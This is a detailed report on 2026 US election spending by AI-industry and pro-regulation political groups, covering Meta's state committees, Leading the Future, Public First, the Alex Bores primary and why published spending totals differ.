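The only known donations from people who favored strict rules were very small. Anthropic employees gave $11,200 to Illinois campaigns, according to Transformer. Of that, Daniel Ziegler, a senior manager, gave $5,500 to State Representative Daniel Didech, and Steven Bills divided $4,500 among Didech and Representatives Laura Faver Dias and Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz. Didech had sponsored a bill similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but his also required child safety plans that outside auditors would check. The gifts went to legislators who were working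 on AI, and none of the three was running against a candidate Meta supported, as far as published accounts show.

People who listed Google as their employer gave more than $137,000 in Illinois, about twelve times as much, but that total covers more than legislative races. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, made the largest gift, $50,000 to Rahm Emanuel's committee for the Chicago mayoral election.

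Public First nearly entered an Illinois race, though again one for Congress. It filed notice that it would spend $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate whom Leading the Future supported. The filing became public the day Jackson attended a memorial for his father, the civil rights leader. Public First dropped the plan after Illinois Democrats and the Congressional Black Caucus objected, but Jackson still lost. Transformer's tracker therefore shows $2.57 million in AI super PAC money in the state's federal races, all from the industry side.

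Meta was paying for influence over what the Illinois legislature would do from 2027 on. Three of the four candidates were not yet in office, so winning all four primaries could not have stopped the AI safety bill that legislators passed that spring.

### Texas: Forge the Future and the comptroller's race

Forge the Future Project spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans before the Texas primary on March 3. Meta gave it $1.365 million in February alone, according to Waltens's *Meta-backed PAC pumps over $1.2 million into Texas Republican primaries*. Waltens, an editor at the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard, took the figures from the committee's state filings.

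| Candidate | Office | Approximate support from Forge the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | State comptroller | $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | $215,000 in all |

Hancock received the most, but comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, is not a legislative office. About $735,000 went to legislative races, most of it to the three Senate candidates. Texas has 31 state senators, fewer than its 38 US House members, so its state Senate districts are unusually large and expensive to campaign in. The eight House incumbents got between $9,000 and $38,000 each.

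Nearly every Texas legislator who sought another term was on course to win, according to Texas Tribune's *Incumbents prevail in Texas legislative races amid proxy battles over casinos* (2026). Representative Morgan Meyer, who received about $29,000, was among the winners. He also had the support of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that celebrated his victory as its own. Small donations to likely winners make little difference to the result, but they give a company a better chance of a hearing when the legislature meets.

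Meta has a particular stake in Texas, where it owns data center campuses and where state and local officials have argued over whether to regulate such projects because of their effect on the water supply. The Texas Tribune reported that the leaders of both chambers had listed data centers among their priorities for the 2027 session. Waltens added that lawmakers were also likely to revisit AI regulation, though Meta had not said publicly which policies it wanted in the state.

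Voters would have learned little about this from the campaign. The committee's ad for Hancock was about his efforts to keep taxes low and did not mention AI or data centers, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The most expensive Texas House primaries were about legalizing casinos and limiting lawsuits.

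Leading the Future endorsed two of Meta's three Senate candidates, Ashby and Ligon, but not until April, seven weeks after the March primary.

All of the pro-regulation groups' reported spending in Texas in 2026 went to races for the US House. Transformer's tracker records $1.49 million from such groups in support of Carlos De La Cruz in the 35th district. In the 9th, they spent about $905,000 to support Alexandra Mealer and $98,000 to oppose her fellow Republican Briscoe Cain. Democrats won both seats in November. The groups' spending on the two races totaled about $2.5 million, twice what Meta's Forge the Future spent on Texas state candidates.

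### California: the fight over taxes and unions

Meta's first state committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, seems to have done little in the state. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, listed it as dormant in June, the month of California's primary, along with Meta's national committee, the $45 million American Technology Excellence Project. The $45 million may still have been used, because a committee that buys no ads itself can pass money to others. The Houston Chronicle, for example, described Forge the Future as having a $45 million investment from Meta.

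Most of Meta's known legislative spending in California went through California Leads, the committee that Meta and Google set up with $10 million. The committee supported business-friendly candidates for the Assembly and state Senate, from the southern end of San Francisco Bay to downtown Los Angeles.

Grow California, the other large technology-funded committee, had different donors and a different purpose. Chris Larsen of Ripple and the venture capitalist Tim Draper started it in about September 2025 with $5 million each. Commitments to its committees and affiliated nonprofits later reached about $40 million, according to Tipple's *The Sleeping Giant Is In Your District Too*. Tipple, who lives in a district where the group spent money, strongly opposes it, but she quotes Larsen as saying that unions had too much influence over the legislature and that he wanted to fund a pro-business "counterforce."

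The immediate cause was a union-backed proposal for a one-time 5 percent tax on net worth above $1 billion, which would have included gains on unsold assets. "They woke up the sleeping giant like I have never seen," Larsen said of its designers. Grow California was active in eight legislative races, and public sector or service unions supported every candidate it opposed.

Tipple argues that these donors also wanted legislators who would not "put guardrails on AI." That is plausible for some of them, but it does not fit Larsen well, because in the same months he was spending millions through You Can Push Back to help Alex Bores. He gave taxes and unions as his reasons for spending in California, and there is no good evidence that Grow California chose its candidates for their views on AI.

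California Leads is harder to classify. Google and Meta both build advanced AI, and California had passed SB 53 the year before. But they are also large employers and taxpayers, and a "business-friendly" candidate would suit them on many issues besides AI. Together, the two committees had spent more than $14 million on legislative races by the end of the primary. Since California Leads had started with about $10 million, several million probably came from Grow California. The amount spent on account of AI was therefore well below $14 million, though the published accounts don't allow a closer estimate.

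### California's unions as the opposing side

The unions that Larsen wanted to weaken were the main organized supporters of the candidates his group attacked. Tipple names the Service Employees International Union, the California Nurses Association and the teachers' unions. They give money to candidates and send members to knock on doors and get voters to the polls. Much of this help is volunteer labor, so spending reports understate it. Tipple gives no total for what the unions spent on these races, so the two sides' spending can't be compared.

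In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, Grow California paid for more than $500,000 in attack ads against Jackie Elward, a Rohnert Park city council member and educator with labor support. She still finished in the top two in June and advanced to the general election against Eric Lucan, a Marin County supervisor. In a Southern California district, the labor leader Ada Briceño made the money a campaign issue, accusing the donors of trying to "buy this district."

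These unions opposed technology donors to defend a tax proposal and their own influence in the legislature. That opposition alone doesn't make them pro-regulation groups, and a candidate they backed might have had no firm view on AI. Some unions did help fund Guardrails Alliance, but it was active only in races for Congress.

Early assessments of the technology industry's performance in California's primary differed by office. *Tech Bet Big on California* (Smith, 2026) called the industry the one clear loser of the night. Its best-known candidate, San José mayor Matt Mahan, had lost in the race for governor. Three weeks later, *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (Madden, 2026) reported that industry advocates cited wins in legislative and local races as evidence of momentum.

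Phoenix Project's *The astroturf network goes statewide* agrees with the advocates on this point, although the group campaigns against technology money in politics. It ranks California Leads and Grow California as the most successful of the industry's political organizations in the state. It attributes success in local Los Angeles races to backing candidates with deep roots in their communities and running ads that hid the connection to technology companies. It also gives cost as a reason, calling $1 million in a race for governor "a drop in the bucket." The industry did best in races where its money had the most effect and voters were least likely to know who had paid.

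### Alabama, Georgia, Ohio and the endorsements of legislative leaders

Jenkins lists Alabama, Georgia and Ohio among the states that received most of the AI money in state races, but he does not say how much each received or which candidates it helped. In Georgia, Leading the Future endorsed state senators John Albers and Shawn Still. The network had planned to begin in four states, including Ohio, but none of its first 18 legislative endorsements were in Ohio or Alabama. No pro-regulation group is known to have entered a legislative race in Alabama, Georgia or Ohio.

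All 18 of those candidates were Republicans, and the network said Democrats would follow. Two of them were House speakers, Matt Hall of Michigan and Daniel Perez of Florida. Perez had blocked DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. A speaker can often stop a bill by not scheduling a vote on it, so one friendly speaker may be more useful to the industry than a dozen ordinary members.

Leading the Future gave two explanations for its interest in state races. Its strategist Zac Moffatt said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right." In August its spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level, because states acting separately could not easily both protect people and encourage innovation. Both statements make sense if the network wanted state legislators who would leave most AI rules to Congress.

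### Why pro-regulation groups stayed out

Public First Action says that it "strongly supports the work of state and local legislatures" on AI. Its affiliated super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by late June, according to WYSU (2026), but neither they nor the nonprofit had any known spending on state legislative races. The group has not publicly explained why.

Congress could override every state AI law at once, so a group with limited money might reasonably defend those laws in Washington first, especially since Leading the Future was spending most of its own money there. The candidates Meta backed were also poor targets. The four in Illinois had no clear record on AI, and a group attacking a little-known legislator for receiving Meta's help would have had to tell voters who the legislator was before explaining why the help mattered.

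The groups may also have thought that they did not need more votes in the legislatures, where ordinary members were already willing to vote for AI rules. Illinois passed its AI bill almost unanimously, a Utah House committee did the same with HB 286, and the Florida Senate approved DeSantis's AI bill overwhelmingly. Most of the bills that failed did so because a governor, a speaker or the White House opposed them. Riccardi reported that resistance from the Trump administration also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri.

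Lobbying can also stop a bill without changing who holds the seats. Priestley, Fiefia's partner on the AI task force, said 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill in 2025. Like many state legislators, she has a separate full-time job. The legislature passed her bill, but the governor vetoed it.

These are good reasons not to counter Meta's spending in every race, but they are less convincing for Fiefia, who had a clear record on AI, a well-defined opponent and a district where $100,000 would have been a large sum. He won without Public First's help, but the group could not have known he would when it spent nearly nine times as much on Maloy.

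## The Alex Bores race for Congress

Alex Bores ran for the US House, so all the spending on his race was federal. The race still matters for state politics because Leading the Future attacked him over a law he had written in the New York State Assembly. The race also drew more pro-regulation money than any other in 2026. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, and the two sides still disagree about what other state legislators should learn from his defeat.

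### How Bores became the first target

Bores worked at the data analysis company Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and quit over its work on deportations, Wimbish reported. He won his Assembly seat in 2022 and later co-wrote the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety protocols and report incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary winner was very likely to take the seat.

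Leading the Future named Bores its first target on November 17, 2025. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Three weeks later, the group said it would spend at least $10 million against him, Bores (2026) recalled in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation. It ended up spending a little over $8.1 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

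### Why Leading the Future accepted his law but opposed him

Leading the Future now says it supports the RAISE Act. This is partly a matter of timing, because Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill when the group announced its campaign against Bores. She signed it in December, after legislators had weakened it in ways that brought it closer to California's law. The group accepted the weaker version but, as CNBC reported, opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. In Congress, he could have pushed for that stronger version nationwide.

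Bores's support for the RAISE Act cannot be the only reason Leading the Future targeted him. Lasher, also a state assemblyman, co-sponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers, but the super PAC did not target him.

The difference was that Bores had led the effort. The group's message to politicians was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, according to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade association Chamber of Progress (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores, who has a computer science degree, thought the industry feared a legislator who understood its business. That explanation flatters him, but it is also consistent with the group's decision to ignore Lasher.

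Molly White told NPR that one fairly junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next couple of years. If she is right, $8 million was a lot to spend on keeping Bores out of the House, and the spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians.

### Who spent what

Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race in February with $450,000. By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By June 4, AI groups had spent $5.5 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him, as Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* shows.

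Most of the pro-Bores money came after June 4. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.01 million by then and spent about $10.2 million more in the last 19 days, or 77 percent of its $13.2 million total. The $2 million transfer from Public First PAC arrived in that period.

| Group | Position | Spending on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
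| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $582,000 by June 4 |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $285,000 |
| Stand For New York (Michael Bloomberg) | For Lasher | $10 million |

The Jobs and Democracy PAC figure comes from Citation Needed, the Larsen figure from NPR, and the Guardrails Alliance figure from Jenkins. Transformer's *Dream NYC* reports that Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC had raised by the end of March. Stand For New York was not an AI group. Its only funder was Bloomberg, the former mayor, as West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* noted. Lasher had once worked for Bloomberg.

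The ad firm AdImpact ranked the contest the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI spending on the race range from about $20 million to more than $29 million, partly because they were published at different times. The Washington Examiner's figure of roughly $20 million and West Side Spirit's figure of $11 million for Public First both appeared in reports on the primary result, probably before the last filings were in.

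NPR reported more than $23 million in spending by mid-July, but Sledge counted $21.3 million in late October. Spending on a June primary does not fall afterward, so NPR probably included more groups. Sledge counted only the two main networks, whose $8.1 million and $13.2 million add up to exactly $21.3 million. NPR counted groups "linked to" OpenAI and Anthropic, which could include Dream NYC because of Ziegler's money.

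The arithmetic supports this. Jenkins reported that three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million for Bores. If they were Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, Dream NYC spent a little over $2 million, and adding that to Sledge's figure gives more than $23 million. But Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First itself, which would also bring the two networks' total to about $23 million. Stan's figure may include Dream NYC or come from a different reading of the filings.

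The larger totals cover more groups. Rogelberg's $27 million combines $19 million from all the pro-regulation PACs with Leading the Future's $8 million. NPR reports more than $29 million from all "AI and tech groups" but doesn't list them. Sledge's figure is best for comparing the two main networks, and Rogelberg's is better for the AI fight as a whole. None of these totals includes Bloomberg's $10 million.

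### More than half of Public First's election spending

The $13.2 million for Bores equals 57 percent of the $23.3 million that Public First's super PACs had spent on federal races by October.

The share depends somewhat on what counts as election spending. Adding the roughly $2 million in ads for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race, a state contest, raises the total to $25.3 million and lowers the share to 52 percent. Using Stan's $15 million for Bores, which also raises the federal total by $1.8 million, gives 60 percent. The share is much lower, about 34 percent of $38.3 million, only if the total includes Public First Action's whole $15 million summer project for Republicans, which the group called policy advocacy.

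Under the narrower, more common definition, the network spent more on one House primary than on all its other candidates combined. The two candidates it chose between had co-sponsored the same AI law.

### Was it a local result?

Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to AInauten News' *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third.

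Lasher would probably have won without Leading the Future's help. Nadler had chosen him as his successor, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported, and Rogelberg wrote that Lasher was expected to beat Bores. He also had Bloomberg's $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent. Voters who wanted stricter AI rules could vote for him without giving up that goal.

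AI was probably not the main issue for most of these voters. Blue Rose Research, David Shor's firm, surveyed more than 6,000 US voters and found that AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39. Voters in a wealthy Manhattan district that had seen months of AI ads may have ranked it differently.

Outside money does not seem to have given either man a large advantage. Groups supporting Bores spent about $19 million, while Leading the Future and Bloomberg's super PAC together spent about $18 million to defeat him or elect Lasher. These totals exclude the candidates' own campaign spending, but they make it hard to argue that the industry simply bought the result.

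### Did the attacks help Bores?

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." He also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Asked about it, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

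The attacks gave Bores a campaign issue. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about him. Think Big's ad called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one of them used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC sent to destroy him.

But the rise in his support is weak evidence of a backlash. Bores had only just entered the race when Leading the Future named him, and a serious candidate can expect to gain support as voters get to know him. The pro-regulation groups' $19 million in support would have raised his standing too.

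The available polls from the early months disagree, so they don't separate these effects. In March, when the two networks had spent $2.55 million, each gave Transformer a poll. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's poll showed Bores ahead and Leading the Future's did not. Each group had an interest in its own result.

There is better evidence that the race became a burden for the industry afterward. Sledge suggests that it led the industry's super PACs to keep a low profile, and they spent little on competitive races in the fall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But public anger over data centers and jobs was also growing, and could have led to the same retreat even if Bores had never run.

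Pro-regulation money could become a liability too. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them, even though one side's policies were closer to his own. According to Rogelberg, he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Public First got a likely vote for stronger rules, but from someone who owed it nothing. Kovacevich thought the group had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation.

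### Would other state lawmakers take it as a warning?

A week before the primary, Bores argued that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" on every statehouse and congressional office. He wrote that Leading the Future's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, and that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI. After losing, he said the example was "not the one the AI oligarchs intended," because they had learned how ready people were to push back.

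He had a reason to give the warning before the vote, when it could motivate supporters to turn out, and the more hopeful version afterward, when it made the campaign seem worthwhile. The result cannot settle the question, because $8 million in attack ads might frighten a legislator even if local factors decided the race.

Legislators' actions during the attacks are more useful evidence. In the spring, months after Leading the Future had named Bores as a target, Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill modeled partly on his. That suggests ordinary members had little fear of being attacked, but they may have noticed that Lasher had voted for such a law without suffering politically. The few legislators who write and lead these bills have the most to fear, and there is no record when someone decides not to introduce one.

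Public First's spending offered those few some reassurance. Kovacevich described its message as a promise to support politicians who lead on AI regulation. Bores got that support when he ran for Congress, but Doug Fiefia, who had sponsored Utah's AI bill and whose state Senate primary was the same day as Bores's, received no reported help from the network.

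## How the two sides' spending compares

Over the whole campaign, the industry side raised more than pro-regulation groups and, by most measures, spent more. Its lead was largest in state races, where the figures are least reliable, and smallest in federal races. The Bores race was an exception, with pro-regulation groups outspending Leading the Future by more than two to one.

The table gives the latest figures for each network. Leading the Future's federal figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which covers spending through the November election. Public First's figure is Citation Needed's October count of $23.3 million plus $600,000 that the network later spent against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that later spending. The spending figure for Meta's own committees comes from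 the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. "None known" means that no published account shows such spending.

| Network | Raised | Spent on federal races | Spent on state races | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8M in federal filings; over $140M by its own count | $37.6M | At least $2.8M | Filings and federal: early December; own count: April; state: August |
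| Meta's own committees | $65M planned | None known | At least $1.9M | June |
| California Leads (Meta and Google) | About $10M | None known | Unknown | June |
| Public First | About $25M in federal filings; over $100M by its own and Anthropic's statements | At least $23.9M | Over $2M in Florida; Tennessee unknown | Filings: September 30; federal: early November; state: August |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7M, including its nonprofit | $0.9M, plus $1.2M announced | None known | October and November |
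| Tomorrow Together | Unknown | $6.5M announced | None known | October |
| You Can Push Back | Unknown | At least $4.3M | None known | November |

The two large networks each have two fundraising figures because their super PACs report to the FEC but their nonprofits do not. Public First's higher figure adds Anthropic's July gift to the total the group announced in June. A person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so the June total does not include the July gift.

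Meta planned to spend $65 million, but much of it may never have reached a campaign, because its two largest committees were dormant in June.

### The ratio of industry to pro-regulation money

Leading the Future raised about $3.20 for every dollar Public First raised, according to federal filings. According to the groups' own statements, the ratio is 1.4 to 1, or $140 million to $100 million. Adding Meta's $65 million to Leading the Future's total and Guardrails' $11.7 million to Public First's raises it to 1.8 to 1. The groups' own totals include a lot of money that was never available for campaigns, such as the $40 million that Anthropic barred from election use.

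On federal races, Leading the Future spent about $1.60 for every dollar Public First spent, but the two sides are nearly even when smaller pro-regulation groups are included. The pro-regulation groups in the table, together with Dream NYC, reported or announced about $37 million in federal spending, compared with Leading the Future's $37.6 million. This comparison slightly favors the pro-regulation side because it assumes that groups spent everything they announced and leaves out smaller industry committees.

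A separate count gives a similar result. On election day, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put federal spending by all AI committees at $79 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $41 million from the other committees, but not all of that was pro-regulation money. About $2 million came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that ran an ad promoting AI and warning that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit."

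The ratio is most lopsided in state races, at about 10 to 1. That figure comes from dividing the Tech Oversight Project's August count of industry spending, more than $20 million, by the roughly $2 million that Public First spent in Florida.

That ratio is also the easiest to dispute. The table's industry rows account for at most $15 million of the $20 million, so at least $5 million went to races or through committees not identified in published reports. Much of the California spending was probably about business and tax issues, and without California Leads' $10 million, the ratio is about 5 to 1. If only money traced to named candidates counts, the ratio is a little over 2 to 1 ($4.7 million to $2 million).

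All of the pro-regulation money in that last comparison supported Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future also supported. The pro-regulation groups had no known spending in state legislative races, so there is no ratio to calculate for those races.

### Why published totals disagree

The largest figure in the press, $250 million, is mostly cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $170.5 million from crypto committees and $79 million from AI committees as of election day. White reports that one crypto network, Fairshake, spent $154.5 million, four times as much as Leading the Future. The combined total is useful for tracking technology money in general, but it is a poor measure of spending on the fight over AI rules.

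Roughly half of the $79 million came from groups that wanted stronger rules, so even that figure does not measure spending against regulation. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counts super PACs' independent expenditures in federal races. She classes Public First as part of the AI industry, calling it the "Anthropic-backed, self-described 'AI safety' faction of AI money."

Her finding that more AI money helped Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million) can also be misleading. She sorts each expenditure by the party it helped, so an attack on a candidate in a Democratic primary counts as helping Democrats. Leading the Future's $8.2 million against Bores must therefore be in the Democratic total, since she lists only $838,000 in attacks that helped Republicans.

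The Tech Oversight Project's total is much larger because it includes money that groups had raised but not spent. Its *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) listed more than $237 million raised and more than $54 million spent by 17 PACs as of June 12. The page uses records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as well as the FEC, which helps it find state money because some groups that work only on state elections report to the IRS. It excludes crypto money. It presents the money as Big Tech's but also notes each group's stance on regulation, so its totals may include money from both sides.

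Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million counts contributions rather than spending, and it groups Anthropic and OpenAI together. It excludes crypto money and does not separate federal from state races.

The center's total of $180 million equals the sum of four known amounts: $65 million from Meta, $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $40 million from Anthropic, and $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The match may be a coincidence. If the center did use these amounts, more than a third of its total was Meta's money for state races, and more than a fifth was money that Anthropic had barred from use in elections.

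Only the $48 million that Curi reported in October covers the pro-regulation side alone. It combines groups' spending with individuals' donations, does not separate federal from state races, and comes from an analysis whose author Axios did not name. The known pro-regulation groups had made less than $30 million in independent expenditures by then. The other $18 million or more could be gifts to candidates, ads by nonprofits, or money counted twice, once when a donor gave it and again when a super PAC spent it. Comparing the $48 million with Leading the Future's independent expenditures would make the pro-regulation side look stronger than it was.

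OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that reporters often use for federal election data, compiles what each committee raises and spends. Its labels for super PACs, liberal or conservative, help little here because both AI networks have an arm for each party. Calculating an industry total from its data requires choosing which committees to include and whether to count Anthropic's money.

Trackers can report different totals even for a single network. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $11.3 million on March 6. Five weeks later, Transformer's total for the whole industry side was only $8.15 million. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* also uses state filings, and Leading the Future had sent $3 million to its Florida committee on March 4. That transfer would explain the difference if the tracker counted it as spending.

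Citation Needed's fundraising total for Public First is more obviously incomplete. In October it showed the network's three super PACs raising $12.9 million, little more than half of what they had spent. It listed Jobs and Democracy PAC as having raised $2.9 million, while Transformer's tracker put the figure at $20.74 million. The lower figure appears to leave out most of what the network's nonprofit gave after April. Using the $12.9 million total would put the industry's fundraising lead at more than 6 to 1, about twice the real one.

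### How the gap changed during the year

Leading the Future started the election year far ahead. The group said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. Public First's only recorded transfer to a super PAC at that point was $50,000.

The $125 million probably included money that donors had pledged but not yet given. The large 2025 gifts in Citation Needed's list total a little over $50 million. Some of the rest may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, but the launch donors had also pledged money for 2026.

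By April 10, industry-side groups had spent $8.15 million on federal races, 2.3 times the $3.56 million spent by pro-regulation groups, according to Transformer. By early July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed $24.7 million in spending by Leading the Future, 1.2 times Public First's $20.8 million. Public First's late spending on Bores closed most of the gap.

Public First's super PACs had little money left afterward. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the Democratic PAC ended June with about $1.3 million and the Republican PAC with nearly $315,000. Guardrails Alliance, less than two weeks old, had nearly $400,000, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Leading the Future's main committee had about $31 million.

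From early July to the election, Leading the Future spent another $12.9 million on federal races, and Public First's super PACs spent about $3.1 million more. That widened the overall gap again, to about 1.6 to 1. But federal totals for independent expenditures exclude the ads for Republicans that Public First's nonprofit ran in those months. Including the first $7 million of those ads, Public First spent about $10 million after June, although some of that money promoted Donalds, who was running for state office.

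The nonprofit could probably have spent more, because its fundraising had surged in June. By its own count, it had raised over $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, about three times what it had given its super PACs by the fall. It does not publish its cash balance, so outsiders cannot tell how much it held back.

Leading the Future held back a lot of its money. It had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and its latest filings showed $34 million in cash across the network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal records. The network's independent expenditures for the whole cycle were less than half of what its committees had raised.

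Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." If he is right, the network kept its money because spending it might have hurt its candidates. But a large reserve is also useful in the strategy Leading the Future copied from Fairshake, because politicians may avoid opposing a group that still has money to spend against them. Super PACs can also save money for later elections, so the network may enter the next cycle with another early lead.

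### Brockman's withdrawn $25 million

Leading the Future would have had an even larger reserve if the Brockmans had given as much as it expected. The group had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. The money had not arrived by the end of the second quarter.

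Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message in June that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time." He wrote that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Brockman had called the donation personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. He had also said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The public did not learn of the withdrawal until September 30.

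Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. The group itself can have had little influence on him. It launched on June 18, less than two weeks before he wrote to his staff, when the gift was already more than two months late. A group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails, but not until July. Staff discontent that predated Guardrails is a more likely cause, and it fits Brockman's own explanation.

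With the missing $25 million gift, Leading the Future would have outraised Public First by about 4 to 1 in federal filings, instead of 3 to 1. The gift probably would not have changed the campaign, because the group was already leaving tens of millions of dollars unspent.

The withdrawal also casts doubt on the network's announced totals. If the $140 million it claimed in April included the Brockmans' pledge, the real figure was closer to $115 million. The network's fundraising also slowed, with Citation Needed's total for its super PACs rising by only about $5 million between early July and December.

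### Campaign Legal Center: the same problem on both sides

Campaign Legal Center sees super PAC influence as a problem regardless of which side raised more. It argues in its study that a super PAC's presence or absence can determine who can mount a serious campaign, who wins a close race and how the winner later votes. Lobbying continues that influence once the winner is in office. By this reasoning, a second network funded by a few AI donors adds to the problem even if it supports stricter rules.

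The center proposes stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited amounts on elections. Without that framework, both networks' super PACs could not operate as they do now.

The Brockmans and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees reported, or about 93 percent. Public First may have a broader donor base, but outsiders can't verify this because most of its super PACs' money came through the nonprofit. Anthropic supplied up to 40 percent of what the group is thought to have raised.

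Neither network appears to have responded directly to the study. Public First generally defends itself by saying that it speaks for a public that wants safeguards. This is a reasonable case for spending in the short run, since Leading the Future would have been nearly unopposed in federal races if Public First had refused large gifts. But it does not answer the center's objection to a system in which the public needs rich donors before politicians will act on its views. Anthropic argues that its policies would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, which defends the purpose of the money but does not address the center's objection that so few people provide it.

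In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint alleging that Leading the Future's two party affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Sledge later found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, Bot Mutiny reported. Leading the Future did not respond to his request for comment. The allegation does not change the network's spending totals, but if it is correct, the public can see how much the network spent on each candidate but not which firms ultimately received the money.

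## What the ads said and how the candidates fared

Much of this money paid for advertising. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that ads from both large networks often did not mention AI. Many viewers would not have guessed that AI was the reason for the ads. In November, the industry's candidates did badly in close races for Congress, but so did most Republicans, whichever network had supported them.

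### Ads about everything except AI

The ads Koltai reproduces come from searches of Google's public archive of political advertising, covering January 1 to October 23, 2026. The archive holds only ads placed through Google, so it leaves out broadcast television and mail. But readers can easily use it to compare what one funder told different audiences.

Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate told Utah voters that Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican affiliate called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Also in Texas, Public First's Republican super PAC ran a pro-Trump ad for Carlos De La Cruz, and its Democratic super PAC ran an anti-Trump ad for Colin Allred. None of these four ads, all for congressional candidates, mentioned AI.

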